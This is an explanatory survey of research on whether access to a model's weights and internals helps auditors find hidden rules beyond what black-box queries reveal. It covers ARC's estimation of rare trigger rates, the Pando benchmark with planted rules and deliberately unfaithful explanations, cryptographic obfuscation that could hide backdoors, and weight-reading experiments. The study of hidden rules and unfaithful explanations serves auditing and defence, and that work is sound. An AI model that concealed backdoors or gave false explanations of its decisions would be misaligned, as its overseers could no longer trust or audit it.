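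This proves that internals can reveal something that no feasible number of queries would. But the example depends on a function that recognises programs for its own partner, and a planted loan rule contains no such function. Barak and colleagues also proposed a conjecture, now called the *Black-Box Hypothesis*, that internals give no such advantage for certain questions about circuits (networks of and, or and not gates). These are yes/no questions about a circuit's behaviour, such as whether it accepts at least one input. The hypothesis, as stated in *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues, 2017), is that any such question an algorithm can answer efficiently from the circuit can also be answered efficiently from queries and an upper limit on the circuit's size.

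The lock does not refute the hypothesis, because feeding the first program to the second only has to work for one special family of programs, while the hypothesis is about methods that give the right answer for every circuit.

Nobody has proved the hypothesis, and a proof would also show that P differs from NP. If P equalled NP, an efficient algorithm could examine any circuit and decide whether it accepts some input, a problem called *Circuit-SAT*. Deciding this by queries alone can take $2^n$ queries for a circuit with $n$ inputs, so the hypothesis would be false.

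Impagliazzo and colleagues studied what would follow if the Black-Box Hypothesis were false. Their main theorem uses *sensitivity*, the number of a function's outputs that would each change the answer to the question if changed alone. "Does it accept any input?" is as sensitive as possible for a function that rejects everything, because changing any one of the $2^n$ outputs turns the answer from no to yes. They showed that if a question is easy to answer from circuits and highly sensitive for some function with a subexponential-size circuit, then subexponential-size circuits can solve Circuit-SAT. If the answer also depends only on how many inputs the function accepts, polynomial-size circuits can solve Circuit-SAT. They conjecture that the Black-Box Hypothesis is false, meaning that looking inside the circuit helps with some questions of this kind, exactly when Circuit-SAT is easy.

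### Satisfiability

Circuit-SAT is the problem of finding a lock's one accepted input, given the lock's design. *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (2011) introduces it by taking a problem that needs $2^n$ queries and replacing the black box with a circuit. The most studied version is *3-SAT*. A 3-SAT formula has $n$ variables, each true or false, and a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ is true, or $x_4$ is false, or $x_7$ is true". The task is to decide whether some setting of the variables satisfies every clause.

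An analyst with queries alone may need up to $2^n$ of them, as with rules that fire on a single input. Reading the clause above eliminates every setting in which $x_1$ is false, $x_4$ is true and $x_7$ is false, which is an eighth of the total, or 134 million settings with 30 variables. Each clause allows only seven of the eight ways to set its three variables, so an analyst who works through the formula clause by clause needs at most about $7^{n/3}$ attempts, or $1.91^n$. With 90 variables, this is 55 times fewer than the $2^{90}$ queries that an analyst without the formula may need.

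Researchers have found much better methods than this, but for a long time they expected the growth to remain exponential. In 1999, Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), which held that 3-SAT takes at least $2^{\alpha n}$ time for some fixed $\alpha > 0$. *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* reported that most researchers still believed it.

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than $n$, and which also counts the satisfying settings. A Claude model found the core of it with no human input, and the result has a machine-checked proof. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) puts the running time at

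$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The limit of $2^n$ queries still holds, because its proof does not depend on any unproved hypothesis. In theory, then, reading the formula gives a larger advantage than most researchers had thought possible.

OpenAI's algorithm has no practical effect at any size a computer can handle. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that on every formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, the algorithm is an exhaustive search, trying the settings one after another as an analyst with only queries would. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* estimates that no algorithm of the same type gains anything on general 3-SAT below about $2^{6000}$ variables. Practical savings come from older methods, which exploit the clauses much more directly.

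### What the refutation changes

Many proofs that a problem is hard assumed ETH or its stronger version, SETH. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, put the number of such lower bounds in the hundreds, if not thousands. These proofs no longer show that the problems are hard, though many of the problems may still be. The refutation of ETH also provides faster algorithms for some problems. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists vertex cover and independent set among the problems that now have subexponential algorithms, because they translate into 3-SAT without too many variables. It reports that no such translation is known for several problems whose solution has to be connected. The natural encoding of connectedness takes about $n \log n$ variables, which is too many for the new running times to be subexponential in $n$.

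Brunner and colleagues propose rederiving the lost lower bounds from an older and weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. It rules out algorithms that take $2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$ time on formulas of length $L$, for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT $\neq$ W[1]* (2026) points out that the new algorithms do not reduce the exponent by a fixed power, so they do not contradict this assumption. The replacement bounds are only slightly weaker. If a 3-SAT formula of size $s$ translates into a scheduling problem of size $N = s^2$, ETH would have ruled out solving the scheduling problem in $2^{o(\sqrt N)}$ time. The Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out solving it in $2^{N^{0.49}}$ time.

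The new algorithms don't refute the Black-Box Hypothesis either, because it is about polynomial time and they are far slower than that. The theorems of Impagliazzo and colleagues also remain true, but one of them may be weaker evidence than before. Translating a circuit into 3-SAT takes roughly one variable per gate, so the new algorithms already solve Circuit-SAT in time subexponential in the number of gates. If size is measured in gates, that theorem's conclusion that subexponential circuits exist is no longer surprising. The theorem that concludes that polynomial-size circuits exist is unaffected.

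The number of gates also matters when searching a neural network for a trigger. A large network performs far more arithmetic steps than it has inputs, so a formula describing it would have far more variables than the trigger has symbols. The refutation therefore doesn't give a faster way to find the trigger from the weights.

### Estimating an average without running the network

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, studies how to estimate a network's average output, given its weights and a precise description of its inputs. The usual method is to run the network on random inputs and average the results, which requires only queries. ARC looks for methods that calculate the average from the weights instead, and compares the error of the two approaches for the same amount of computation. The problem includes estimating how often a model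 responds to a rare trigger, because the chance of a rare event is the average of an output that is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise.

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how a model's internals could reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose a detector labels an output catastrophic when three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If an analyst can tell from the structure of the model and the detector that the conditions are independent, they can multiply the three probabilities to get a $10^{-18}$ chance of catastrophe. Estimating each probability separately takes about 3 million samples in total, whereas finding a catastrophe by sampling would take about $10^{18}$.

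ARC calls an estimate *mechanistic* if it follows from the network's structure and does not assume that unseen inputs resemble the ones already checked. Suppose a function of $n$ yes/no inputs returns 1 on each of a hundred random inputs, but a rough argument from its structure suggests an average of zero. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic method with no further information would answer $100/2^n$, because it would count the hundred known 1s and keep the estimate of zero for all other inputs. The mechanistic approach makes more sense when the method also receives an explanation of the structure. For example, if the explanation establishes that only ten of a circuit's 100 inputs affect its output, the method can calculate the exact average by checking 1,024 cases.

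The *matching sampling principle* is ARC's conjecture that such an explanation exists for every network. The explanation would be no longer than roughly the weights themselves, and it would let a mechanistic method match the accuracy of any given number of samples in about the time those samples would take. The conjecture isn't fully precise, because ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". It also doesn't require the explanation to be readable. ARC expects it to be as incomprehensible to a person as the network itself, so an analyst could estimate how often a hidden rule fires and still be unable to state the rule.

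The clearest results so far are for networks with random weights. The simplest case is a single unit that outputs $3a + 4b$ when that sum is positive and zero otherwise. If $a$ and $b$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the sum is also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 5, so the average output is exactly $5/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 1.995. Estimating this average by sampling takes about 85,000 draws to reach a standard error of 0.01.

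In a deeper network the values stop being normally distributed after the first layer. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, handle this by tracking *cumulants*. The first cumulants are the means, the second are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure departures from a normal distribution. The method starts with the known cumulants of the input and computes each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's, ending with the mean of the output. Tracking one more order of cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

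For networks of width $n$ and fixed depth, Wu and colleagues prove that their best version reaches a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time of order $n/\varepsilon^2$, while sampling takes time of order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. The proof assumes that the error is small enough ($\varepsilon^2$ at most of order $1/n^2$) and that the activation functions are polynomials. They also ran experiments on networks of width 256 with the more usual ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero. The best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, these versions began to do worse than sampling when they tracked fourth-order cumulants. Quasi-Monte Carlo, a better way of choosing the samples, improved the sampling baseline by a factor of only one to ten.

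The advantage was larger for rare events. The method estimated probabilities around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%, using about as much computation as running 5,695 samples. For events that rare, guessing zero is better than estimating the probability from 5,695 samples. An analyst would need about 1.7 million random queries to have a 95% chance of seeing such an event even once.

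These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has optimised it for the hardware. A random network also has no hidden rule to find, which is the more serious limitation. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the method ignores those. ARC and AIcrowd also limit their contest on this problem to random networks for now, and describe trained networks as the ultimate goal and remarkably hard.

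Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared two ways of estimating how often small transformers produce a rare output. One extrapolates from the activations on ordinary inputs. The other uses gradients to search for inputs that cause the output, then corrects for having searched. Both beat random sampling, and the search did better. So internals can help with rare behaviour in a trained model, but the more successful method used them to choose inputs and still had to run the model.

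Cryptography sets a limit on all such methods. Most cryptographers believe that a weaker form of obfuscation is possible than the one Barak and colleagues ruled out. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* warns that this weaker form could make weights impossible to analyse in the worst case, even to find a backdoor hidden in them. ARC proposes to get around this by watching the training process and recording each piece of structure as it forms. An analyst would then need access to the training run as well as to the finished weights.

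## Decision trees planted in language models, with the models' explanations controlled

Pando uses real models that closely resemble the ten-field loan model in the earlier examples. Zhong and colleagues trained 720 language models to answer a yes-or-no question according to a known decision tree. Each analyst sees the same ten answers from a model, with or without the output of one interpretability tool, and has to predict other answers from that model.

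### The planted trees

Each model answers one of three questions: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request to an AI system breaks policy. Each input has ten fields, five with two possible values (such as new or used for a car) and five with numbers (such as price and horsepower). To make a rule of depth $d$, from one to four, the researchers drew $d$ fields at random and built a tree in which every path checks each of those fields once. They split numeric fields near the median and labelled the *leaves*, where the paths end, so that between 40% and 60% of inputs get a yes.

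Ten yes/no answers can tell apart at most 1,024 rules, which is too few for the deeper trees. If every field had two values and every rule gave yes for exactly half of all inputs, only 20 rules would depend on a single field, but 6,960 would depend on exactly three fields and about 2.6 million on exactly four. The real trees are even more varied, because the cut-off for a number such as price can differ from branch to branch. An analyst with ten answers therefore has to guess part of any deep rule, so a tool could help a lot.

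The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B-instruct, a small Google model with about two billion weights, on 100,000 examples of each rule. The examples came in roughly 1,000 sentence templates, and the later tests used a wording that none of the templates contained. If a model did not exceed 95% accuracy on a validation set, the researchers discarded it and trained another.

### Faithful, missing and unfaithful explanations

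The models differ in what they learned to write after the yes or no. In the *faithful* condition, 240 models learned to add a true reason, such as "because logging = Off". In the *unfaithful* condition, another 240 learned to add a false one. The researchers took the false reasons from a second tree that uses only fields the real rule ignores, so a model that decides by the logging setting might cite the user's access to tools. The remaining 240 learned to answer only yes or no.

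To get a reason from a trained model, the researchers started its reply with the answer it had already given and the word "because", then recorded the next ten tokens. This technique, called *prefilling*, involves no access to the model's internals.

Most analysts used the same two-step program. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, read the ten inputs with their answers, plus a tool's output if the analyst had one, and wrote a rule in English. The older GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 further inputs. The instructions were identical for every analyst. Zhong and colleagues fixed the inputs because some earlier comparisons had given the black-box analyst a large query budget and the tool only a fixed set of prompts. They considered letting each analyst spend a query budget freely, but scores would then also depend on how well the analyst chose its queries.

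### What the tools compute

The gradient tool takes the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" and computes the size of its gradient with respect to each input token's *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents the token. A field's importance is the sum of these sizes over its tokens.

*Relevance patching*, or RelP, modifies the gradient to make it more reliable in deep networks. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), who introduced it in *RelP*, measure it against *activation patching*, the kind of replacement that He and colleagues made in their small networks. The researcher swaps a component's activation $n(x)$ on one input for its value $n(x')$ on another and records how the output $L$ changes. This needs a separate run for every component. *Attribution patching* estimates all the changes at once, as

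$$\big(n(x')-n(x)\big)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial n}.$$

The estimate is poor when the output does not change linearly between the two activations. RelP keeps the formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from a modified backward pass. That pass treats several parts of the network as constants, including the attention weights, the normalisation scale factors and the part of each nonlinear unit that sets how much of the signal passes through.

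A single unit shows why this can help. Suppose the unit outputs $z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. At $z = -1.278$ the output is at its minimum, −0.278, so the gradient is zero. Setting $z$ to zero would raise the output by 0.278, but the gradient predicts no change. RelP holds $\sigma(z)$ at its current value of 0.218 and predicts a rise of $0.218 \times 1.278 = 0.278$. The prediction is exact here only because the new value of $z$ is zero.

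Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared two shortcuts, attribution patching and RelP, with activation patching on 100 pairs of sentences about who gives an object to whom. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. Both shortcuts take two forward passes and one backward pass. Pando uses only RelP's modified backward pass and scores each field as the gradient tool does, without a second input.

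The remaining tools describe what is in the activations. The *logit lens* applies the model's final step to the residual stream at an intermediate layer to list the words the model would favour if it stopped there. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few "features" from a dictionary of thousands, each with an automatically written description. *Circuit tracing* replaces the model's MLP steps with similar sparse networks and draws a graph of how features influence one another, from the input words to the answer. These graphs were so large that the researchers filtered them and cut them to about 200,000 tokens.

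One of the models outputs "yes" for a car if and only if the car is used. On one such car, RelP scored condition highest (7.85), followed by price (6.82) and year (4.80). The logit lens listed mostly punctuation and versions of "yes". Some of the top sparse-autoencoder features were described as relating to programming, legal standards and the arts.

### Accuracy with and without the tools

The table gives the average percentage of held-out decisions that each analyst predicted correctly. Each average covers 240 models.

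| Added to the ten answers | Uses internals | No explanations | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | yes | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | yes | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | yes | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | yes | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | yes | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| The model's explanations (prefilling) | no | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
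| Nothing | no | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Nothing, with a search over trees replacing GPT | no | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |
| Nothing, copying the most similar known input | no | 65.1 | 64.7 | 66.0 |

Most of these scores have a 90% margin of error of a little over two points. Much of this error comes from the mix of easy and hard rules, which is the same for every analyst, so differences within a column are probably more certain than the margins suggest, though the paper does not give margins for them. Comparisons between columns are less reliable because the models in each column have different trees. The analyst with only the ten answers scored 73.0% in the faithful condition and 75.0% in the other two, although it never saw an explanation.

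On models without explanations, RelP raised accuracy by 4.7 points and gradients raised it by 2.9. The other tools did not help. Zhong and colleagues describe them as staying within about one point of the analyst with no tool, but circuit tracing was 1.7 points worse on these models and 2.3 points worse in the faithful condition. Circuit tracing's very long output may have distracted GPT-5.1 from the ten answers.

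When the explanations were faithful, an analyst who read them scored 81.8%, compared with 79.4% for RelP. The explanations could probably have helped more, because each one covers only the path that a single input takes through the tree, and ten tokens are usually too few to list three or four conditions.

Unfaithful explanations slightly lowered the analyst's score, from 75.0% with only the answers to 73.1%. The analyst who read them also named fields from the false tree more often than chance would predict (21.8% against 15.2%). RelP scored 78.7%, close to its results in the other conditions. This is the clearest case in Pando for using internals, since an auditor of a real model may not know whether its explanations are true.

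Even the models that learned only to say yes or no sometimes gave useful reasons when their responses were prefilled. Reading these reasons raised accuracy at depth two from 83.9% to 87.1%. RelP reached 90.4%, so prompting could provide about half of its advantage at that depth.

### A search over trees, using queries alone

The vote among decision trees mentioned earlier shows that GPT-5.1 does not extract all the information in ten answers. The program generates 200,000 random trees of depths one to four, and those that agree with all ten answers vote on each new input. It beat GPT-5.1 with no tool by 2.1 to 3.5 points in the three conditions.

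With the search as the baseline, RelP's uplift shrinks from 4.7 to 2.6 points without explanations, from 6.4 to 3.1 with faithful explanations, and from 3.7 to 0.2 with unfaithful ones. Plain gradients lose nearly all of their uplift. They beat the search by 0.8 points without explanations, but trail it by 0.5 points with faithful explanations and 0.9 with unfaithful ones.

The search has an advantage over the GPT analysts because its programmers knew that every rule was a shallow tree, while GPT-5.1's instructions mentioned only a "pattern or rule". The search also took its candidate cut-offs from the values in the test inputs, though not from the answers to those inputs. RelP's lead over the search therefore does not isolate what internals add, because the two analysts differ in their information about the rule family as well as in their access to internals. A cleaner test, which Zhong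 and colleagues do not report, would feed the relevance scores into the search, for example by giving more votes to trees that use high-scoring fields.

At depth one the search was slightly better than RelP (97.3% against 96.6%), but RelP led by 3.8 points at depth two, 4.7 at depth three and 2.6 at depth four. A tree unrelated to the real rule matches ten answers by chance about once in 1,024 attempts, so roughly 200 of the search's 200,000 trees would match even if none resembled the real rule. At depth four these chance matches probably make up most of the vote, and the search scored 58.2%, barely above the 57.2% of GPT-5.1 with no tool.

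### Naming the fields and predicting the decisions

RelP helped much more with naming the fields in the rule than with predicting decisions. Zhong and colleagues score the named fields with *F1*, which combines precision (the share of named fields that are right) and recall (the share of right fields that the analyst named). On models without explanations, RelP scored 78.4%, the tree search 68.0% and GPT-5.1 with no tool 61.6%. RelP led the tree search by 10.4 points in F1, but by only 2.6 points in accuracy at predicting decisions.

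The gap in F1 between GPT-5.1 with RelP and GPT-5.1 alone grew with tree depth, from 6.1 points at depth one to 22.7 at depth four. At depth four, GPT-5.1 with RelP named only 46.2% of the relevant fields, but 80.8% of the fields it named were right. GPT-5.1 alone named 27.5% of the relevant fields, and 50.1% of the fields it named were right.

To predict well, an analyst must know both the fields and the model's decision for each combination of their values. A tree on three fields has eight leaves. If all are equally common, about a quarter of new inputs land in a leaf that none of the ten examples reached, since $(7/8)^{10} \approx 0.26$. An analyst who knew the three fields and every cut-off, and guessed at random for the unseen leaves, would be right about 87% of the time. With four fields and sixteen leaves, more than half of new inputs land in unseen leaves, and the figure falls to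 about 74%. RelP scored 70.9% and 60.8%. At depth four, much of the error would therefore remain even if a tool identified the fields perfectly.

An analyst can also fail to use the information a tool provides. One depth-three model's rule used colour, horsepower and drivetrain, and an improved version of the RelP analyst received scores that ranked exactly those three fields highest. GPT-5.1 still wrote a rule with only colour and drivetrain, which was right 75% of the time. Its instructions were to start with one or two fields and add more only if necessary.

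Relevance scores help more when the analyst has fewer answers. In the simplified count above, learning which three fields matter cuts the candidates from 6,960 to 58, about as much as seven ideally chosen yes/no queries could. With three answers, RelP led GPT-5.1 alone by about ten points in both the no-explanation and unfaithful conditions. Zhong and colleagues also tested the methods with 5, 20 and 50 answers. All methods improved with more answers and the gaps between them narrowed, but their ranking stayed the same.

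### Why gradients helped and the other tools did not

Zhong and colleagues checked what determines each tool's scores, using the five two-valued fields in 80 of the car models. A useful score should be high when a field is part of the model's rule and low when it isn't. Whether the field was in the rule explained 56% of the variance in RelP's scores and 19% of the variance in gradient scores, beyond what the field's name and value explained. For the logit lens, it explained about 2%, while the field's name alone explained 47%, so the logit lens gave similar results for models with different rules.

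The same pattern appears in a test of whether a field's score on one input shows that the rule uses that field. The measure is the probability that a field scores higher in a model whose rule uses it than in a model whose rule ignores it, where 0.5 is chance level. RelP averaged 0.90 across all ten fields and gradients averaged 0.85. The logit lens and the sparse autoencoders were at 0.50 or 0.51.

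Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unsuccessful tools show what the model represents, while gradients show what affects its decision. A language model that reads about a used car will represent that the car is used, whether or not its rule depends on that. In one sparse-autoencoder variant, an average of 110 active features had descriptions mentioning the car's condition when the rule ignored it, and 123 when the rule used it. This analysis relies on the descriptions, so it would leave out a feature that tracked the rule but had an unhelpful description. The activations may therefore contain more information than the tool delivered.

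Gradients give roughly the information that an analyst could get by changing one field at a time and watching the answer. Zhong and colleagues use a similar test to determine which fields are relevant. They resample a field's value 10,000 times with the others fixed, and count the field as relevant if this changes the output more than 1% of the time. The main experiments did not let analysts alter inputs, so a black-box analyst could not run even a small version of this test. Pando therefore shows that gradients add information beyond ten random queries, but leaves open whether they add any beyond queries an analyst can choose. Zhong and colleagues suggest adaptive querying as a natural next step, especially for deeper trees.

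### Seventy-eight attempts to do better

To see whether a better analyst would be easy to build, Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, spend about 25 hours improving one that combined gradients and prefilling. It tried 78 versions, at a cost of about $600. It could not alter the inputs either.

The biggest early change was switching from gradients to RelP. Later improvements included a list of simple candidate rules with their cut-offs and an instruction to check the proposed rule against all ten examples. More than 45 experiments did not help, including some with sparse autoencoders, attention weights and hidden states. The agent also found that its quick test on four models was unreliable, because the same code could score 83.5% on one run and 77.3% on the next.

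The final version scored 82.7% on car models without explanations, compared with 80.7% for RelP. On the film and policy models, which were not used in development, it scored 80.6%, compared with 79.2% for RelP. With unfaithful explanations it scored 79.5%, one point above the tree search. Most of the gains over RelP are within the margins of error.

Several of the improvements don't depend on model internals. An analyst with only the ten answers could also be given a list of cut-offs and told to check its rule, but the published results don't include a black-box analyst with these additions. Part of the final version's lead over GPT-5.1 alone therefore comes from the extra work that went into it.

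### How far the results extend

The size of the uplift depends on the training format. The researchers trained two further sets of car models, each on a single fixed format. On models without explanations, RelP's lead over GPT-5.1 alone was 6.3 points with the varied templates, 5.2 with a list of fields and values, and 2.2 with one fixed sentence.

Pando's inputs also suit gradients unusually well. Every field that could matter appears by name in the text, so a field can be scored by adding up the scores of its tokens. A real model might base a decision on something that no particular word expresses, such as whether a request sounds like a test. For this reason, Zhong and colleagues say they would trust their negative results more than their positive ones. They argue that tools that fail in such a simple setting are unlikely to succeed in a harder one.

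That argument is weaker for tools built around the original model. The sparse autoencoders and the stand-ins used for circuit tracing came from Gemma before fine-tuning, and the researchers did not adapt them to the planted rules. The fine-tuning made only small changes to parts of the attention layers. These tools could find it easier to detect a rule learned during the model's main training than a planted one.

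The fine-tuning may also have damaged the models. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of the car models that had learned to answer only yes or no. The models' chat quality was 86% of the original Gemma's, and their step-by-step reasoning on school mathematics problems was easy to distinguish from Gemma's. Wang and colleagues retrained models on the same rules with *direct preference optimisation*, which teaches a model to prefer one reply to another, and this recovered much of the loss. In one pair of models, only the retrained version gave a reason when prompted for one. So the lack of explanations in Pando may partly be a side effect of training on one-word answers, and a less damaging training method could give the black-box analyst more information.

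Wang and colleagues then reran nine tools on both versions. The logit lens improved most on the models that had regained the most general knowledge and chat quality. Changes in these quality measures accounted for about a quarter of the variation in its improvement. This suggests that damage from training contributed to the logit lens's poor result in Pando, but does not show that the logit lens would beat queries alone on undamaged models.

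Zhong and colleagues had tried a different remedy, mixing general text into the training of car models with trees of up to depth three. They trained 60 models with each of two kinds of text and concluded that the mixing made no difference to the tools that had failed. However, with ordinary web text, the logit lens scored 82.8% and GPT-5.1 alone scored 78.4%, while with instruction-following examples, the logit lens scored about one percentage point lower than GPT-5.1 alone. With only 60 models per mixture, either difference could be chance.

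### A comparison on ordinary classifiers

Pando's rules are artificial, but *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related comparison on language models fine-tuned for ordinary tasks such as detecting spam, toxicity and sarcasm. The method uses a variant of the logit lens to list words that the model's activations suggest at each position in a text. It picks 16 words whose presence in these lists best separates the model's positive and negative decisions, and fits a weighted sum to predict the decision. The words need not appear in the text. For example, the activations at the word "soooo" in one negative film comment suggested "amazing".

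Across six yes/no tasks, the resulting rules agreed with the model on 88.8% of new inputs, compared with 71.7% for rules built in the same way from 16 words in the text itself. Gao and colleagues also trained a small text model to copy the classifier's output probabilities, using the same 1,194 to 2,400 inputs per task and no internals. This copy agreed on 92.8%, so a comparison with the word rules alone would make the internals look more valuable than they are. When they trained the same text model to predict the 16 internal variables as well as the outputs, and ran the fixed rule on its predictions, agreement was 93.3%. The difference from the plain copy was not significant on any task.

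With over a thousand queries, the internals gave no measurable advantage in predicting these classifiers. They did provide a short, readable rule, which the copy did not. The 16-word rules are a weak test of whether queries alone could also provide one, because single words miss negation, tone and paraphrase. A stronger test might have a separate language model answer 16 simple questions about each text and fit a rule to the answers, but Gao and colleagues did not include this baseline.

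## Small numerical networks audited with and without their weights

Pando's analysts all worked from the same ten answers and could not choose their own queries. In several experiments from November 2026, language models acted as analysts and could choose which queries to send to small networks. These networks took numbers as inputs, such as a patient's age or a radiation dose. In the most direct comparison, the analyst did as well without the weights as with them, provided it could run code and query the network freely.

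### The dispute over reading weights

The experiments followed a high-profile claim in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, could tell what a small network did from its raw weights. Given the 17,253 weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout, and no tools, Astra named the game with 99% confidence. It also edited 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, raising that model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%.

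Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objected that these results came from different techniques. Astra named the games from the weights alone, but fixed Qwen by writing Python programs and running the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, showed that the Qwen edit was equivalent to activation steering, an established method of pushing a model's activations in a chosen direction.

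Naming the games may also be easier than it sounds. Each network took as input a ten-by-ten board with five channels, which had labels such as "agent" and "moving objects". Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, used three lines of code to measure how strongly the first layer responds to each square. A heatmap of the results shows a row along the bottom for Breakout's paddle and a maze for Pac-Man.

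Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the test in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game 12 times out of 12, but did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, so the answers did come from the weights. The team then trained networks on three games of its own. Astra recovered the layout of the board every time but mostly missed what the actions did. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, it located all nine holes and named the game, but inferred that the player collects a mole by stepping on it, when the player actually has to stand still to hit the mole. An analyst able to query the network could have checked this by showing it a board with the player on a mole and seeing which action it chose.

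Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found a similar weakness with image classifiers of about 125,000 weights. Claude Opus 5.5 recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of pictures in ten classes, but it also named CIFAR-10 for three networks trained on pictures of fast food. Ahmed then reordered the outputs of a CIFAR-10 network so that the four vehicle classes were in unusual positions. Claude still found that those four outputs belonged together, but it wrongly gave each one the label of the class normally in that position. For example, it called the aeroplane output "bird". The network was 82% accurate, so running it on a few pictures of aeroplanes would probably have identified that output correctly.

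The game and image tests show that weights contain readable information about what a network does. They do not measure the uplift from access to the weights, because neither included an analyst limited to queries.

In one unusual case, two models recovered a network's complete rule by reading its weights. Astra had written the network, which plays Breakout, itself and made only 815 of its 20,486 weights nonzero. Goworek and colleagues gave the weights and the game's source code to Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 in separate sessions, and told them not to run the network. Both translated it into Python programs that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. Training makes nearly all of a network's weights nonzero, so trained networks are probably harder to read this way.

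### Weights, a calculator or predictions alone

Liu and Yang designed their experiment with simulated patients to separate reading weights from running code. Their networks predict the *log-odds* of death within a month, which is the logarithm of the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. The simulated data contained at most one planted relationship. One kind was a threshold, which added

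$$0.9\,\max(l_3-6,\,0)$$

to the log-odds, where $l_3$ is an invented laboratory value between 0 and 10. The other was an interaction between two more of these values,

$$1.6\,\sigma(l_5)\,\sigma(l_8), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2(x-5)}},$$

which raised the risk only when both were high.

Astra had to write a surrogate model of each network under one of three conditions. In the first, it saw the weights in the prompt and had no tools. In the second, it had a calculator that ran its code and contained both the weights and a prediction function. In the third, the calculator contained only the prediction function. Liu and Yang counted a relationship as recovered if the surrogate contained it with the right sign and at least half the strength it had in the network. The table shows how many runs met this standard. A dash marks a combination they did not test.

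| Weights in the network | Weights in the prompt, no tools | Calculator with the weights | Calculator with predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | – |
| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | – | – |
| 2,817 | – | 6 of 6 | – |
| 3,457 | 8 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 11,009 | – | 6 of 6 | – |
| 38,401 | – | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Without tools, Astra was reliable only on the smaller networks. It also succeeded in all six runs on 105-weight networks with slightly different planted relationships. In two of these networks, reordering the hidden units and flipping the signs of half the units, which changes the weights but not the function, did not change Astra's interpretation. At 3,457 weights, Astra wrote in its failed attempts that it could not carry out the arithmetic it had planned. It instead described how the output changes around one typical patient, which is a poor guide to how it changes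 for other patients.

With the calculator, it recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs and estimated its strength at 85% to 111% of the true value. It raised no false alarms in 21 runs on null models, including six runs without the weights.

The 39 runs cover only nine networks, and Astra studied just four without the weights. Even if the 12 successful runs without weights were independent, they would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 76%. A task on which both analysts always succeed also cannot show which has the advantage. The fit of the surrogates is more informative, because it was not perfect in either condition. With or without the weights, the surrogate explained 92% of the variation in the network's output on the 3,457-weight network with an interaction, and 98% on the 38,401-weight network. But both analysts had to use the same limited set of terms, which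 may have capped their fit at the same level.

Liu and Yang also tested a flaw like one an auditor might meet. They trained a network on records in which many deaths had gone unrecorded among women farmers over 65, who made up about 4% of patients. With the calculator, Astra identified this group almost exactly in three runs with the weights and three without. Astra raised one false alarm on a network trained on unbiased records, in a run with the weights.

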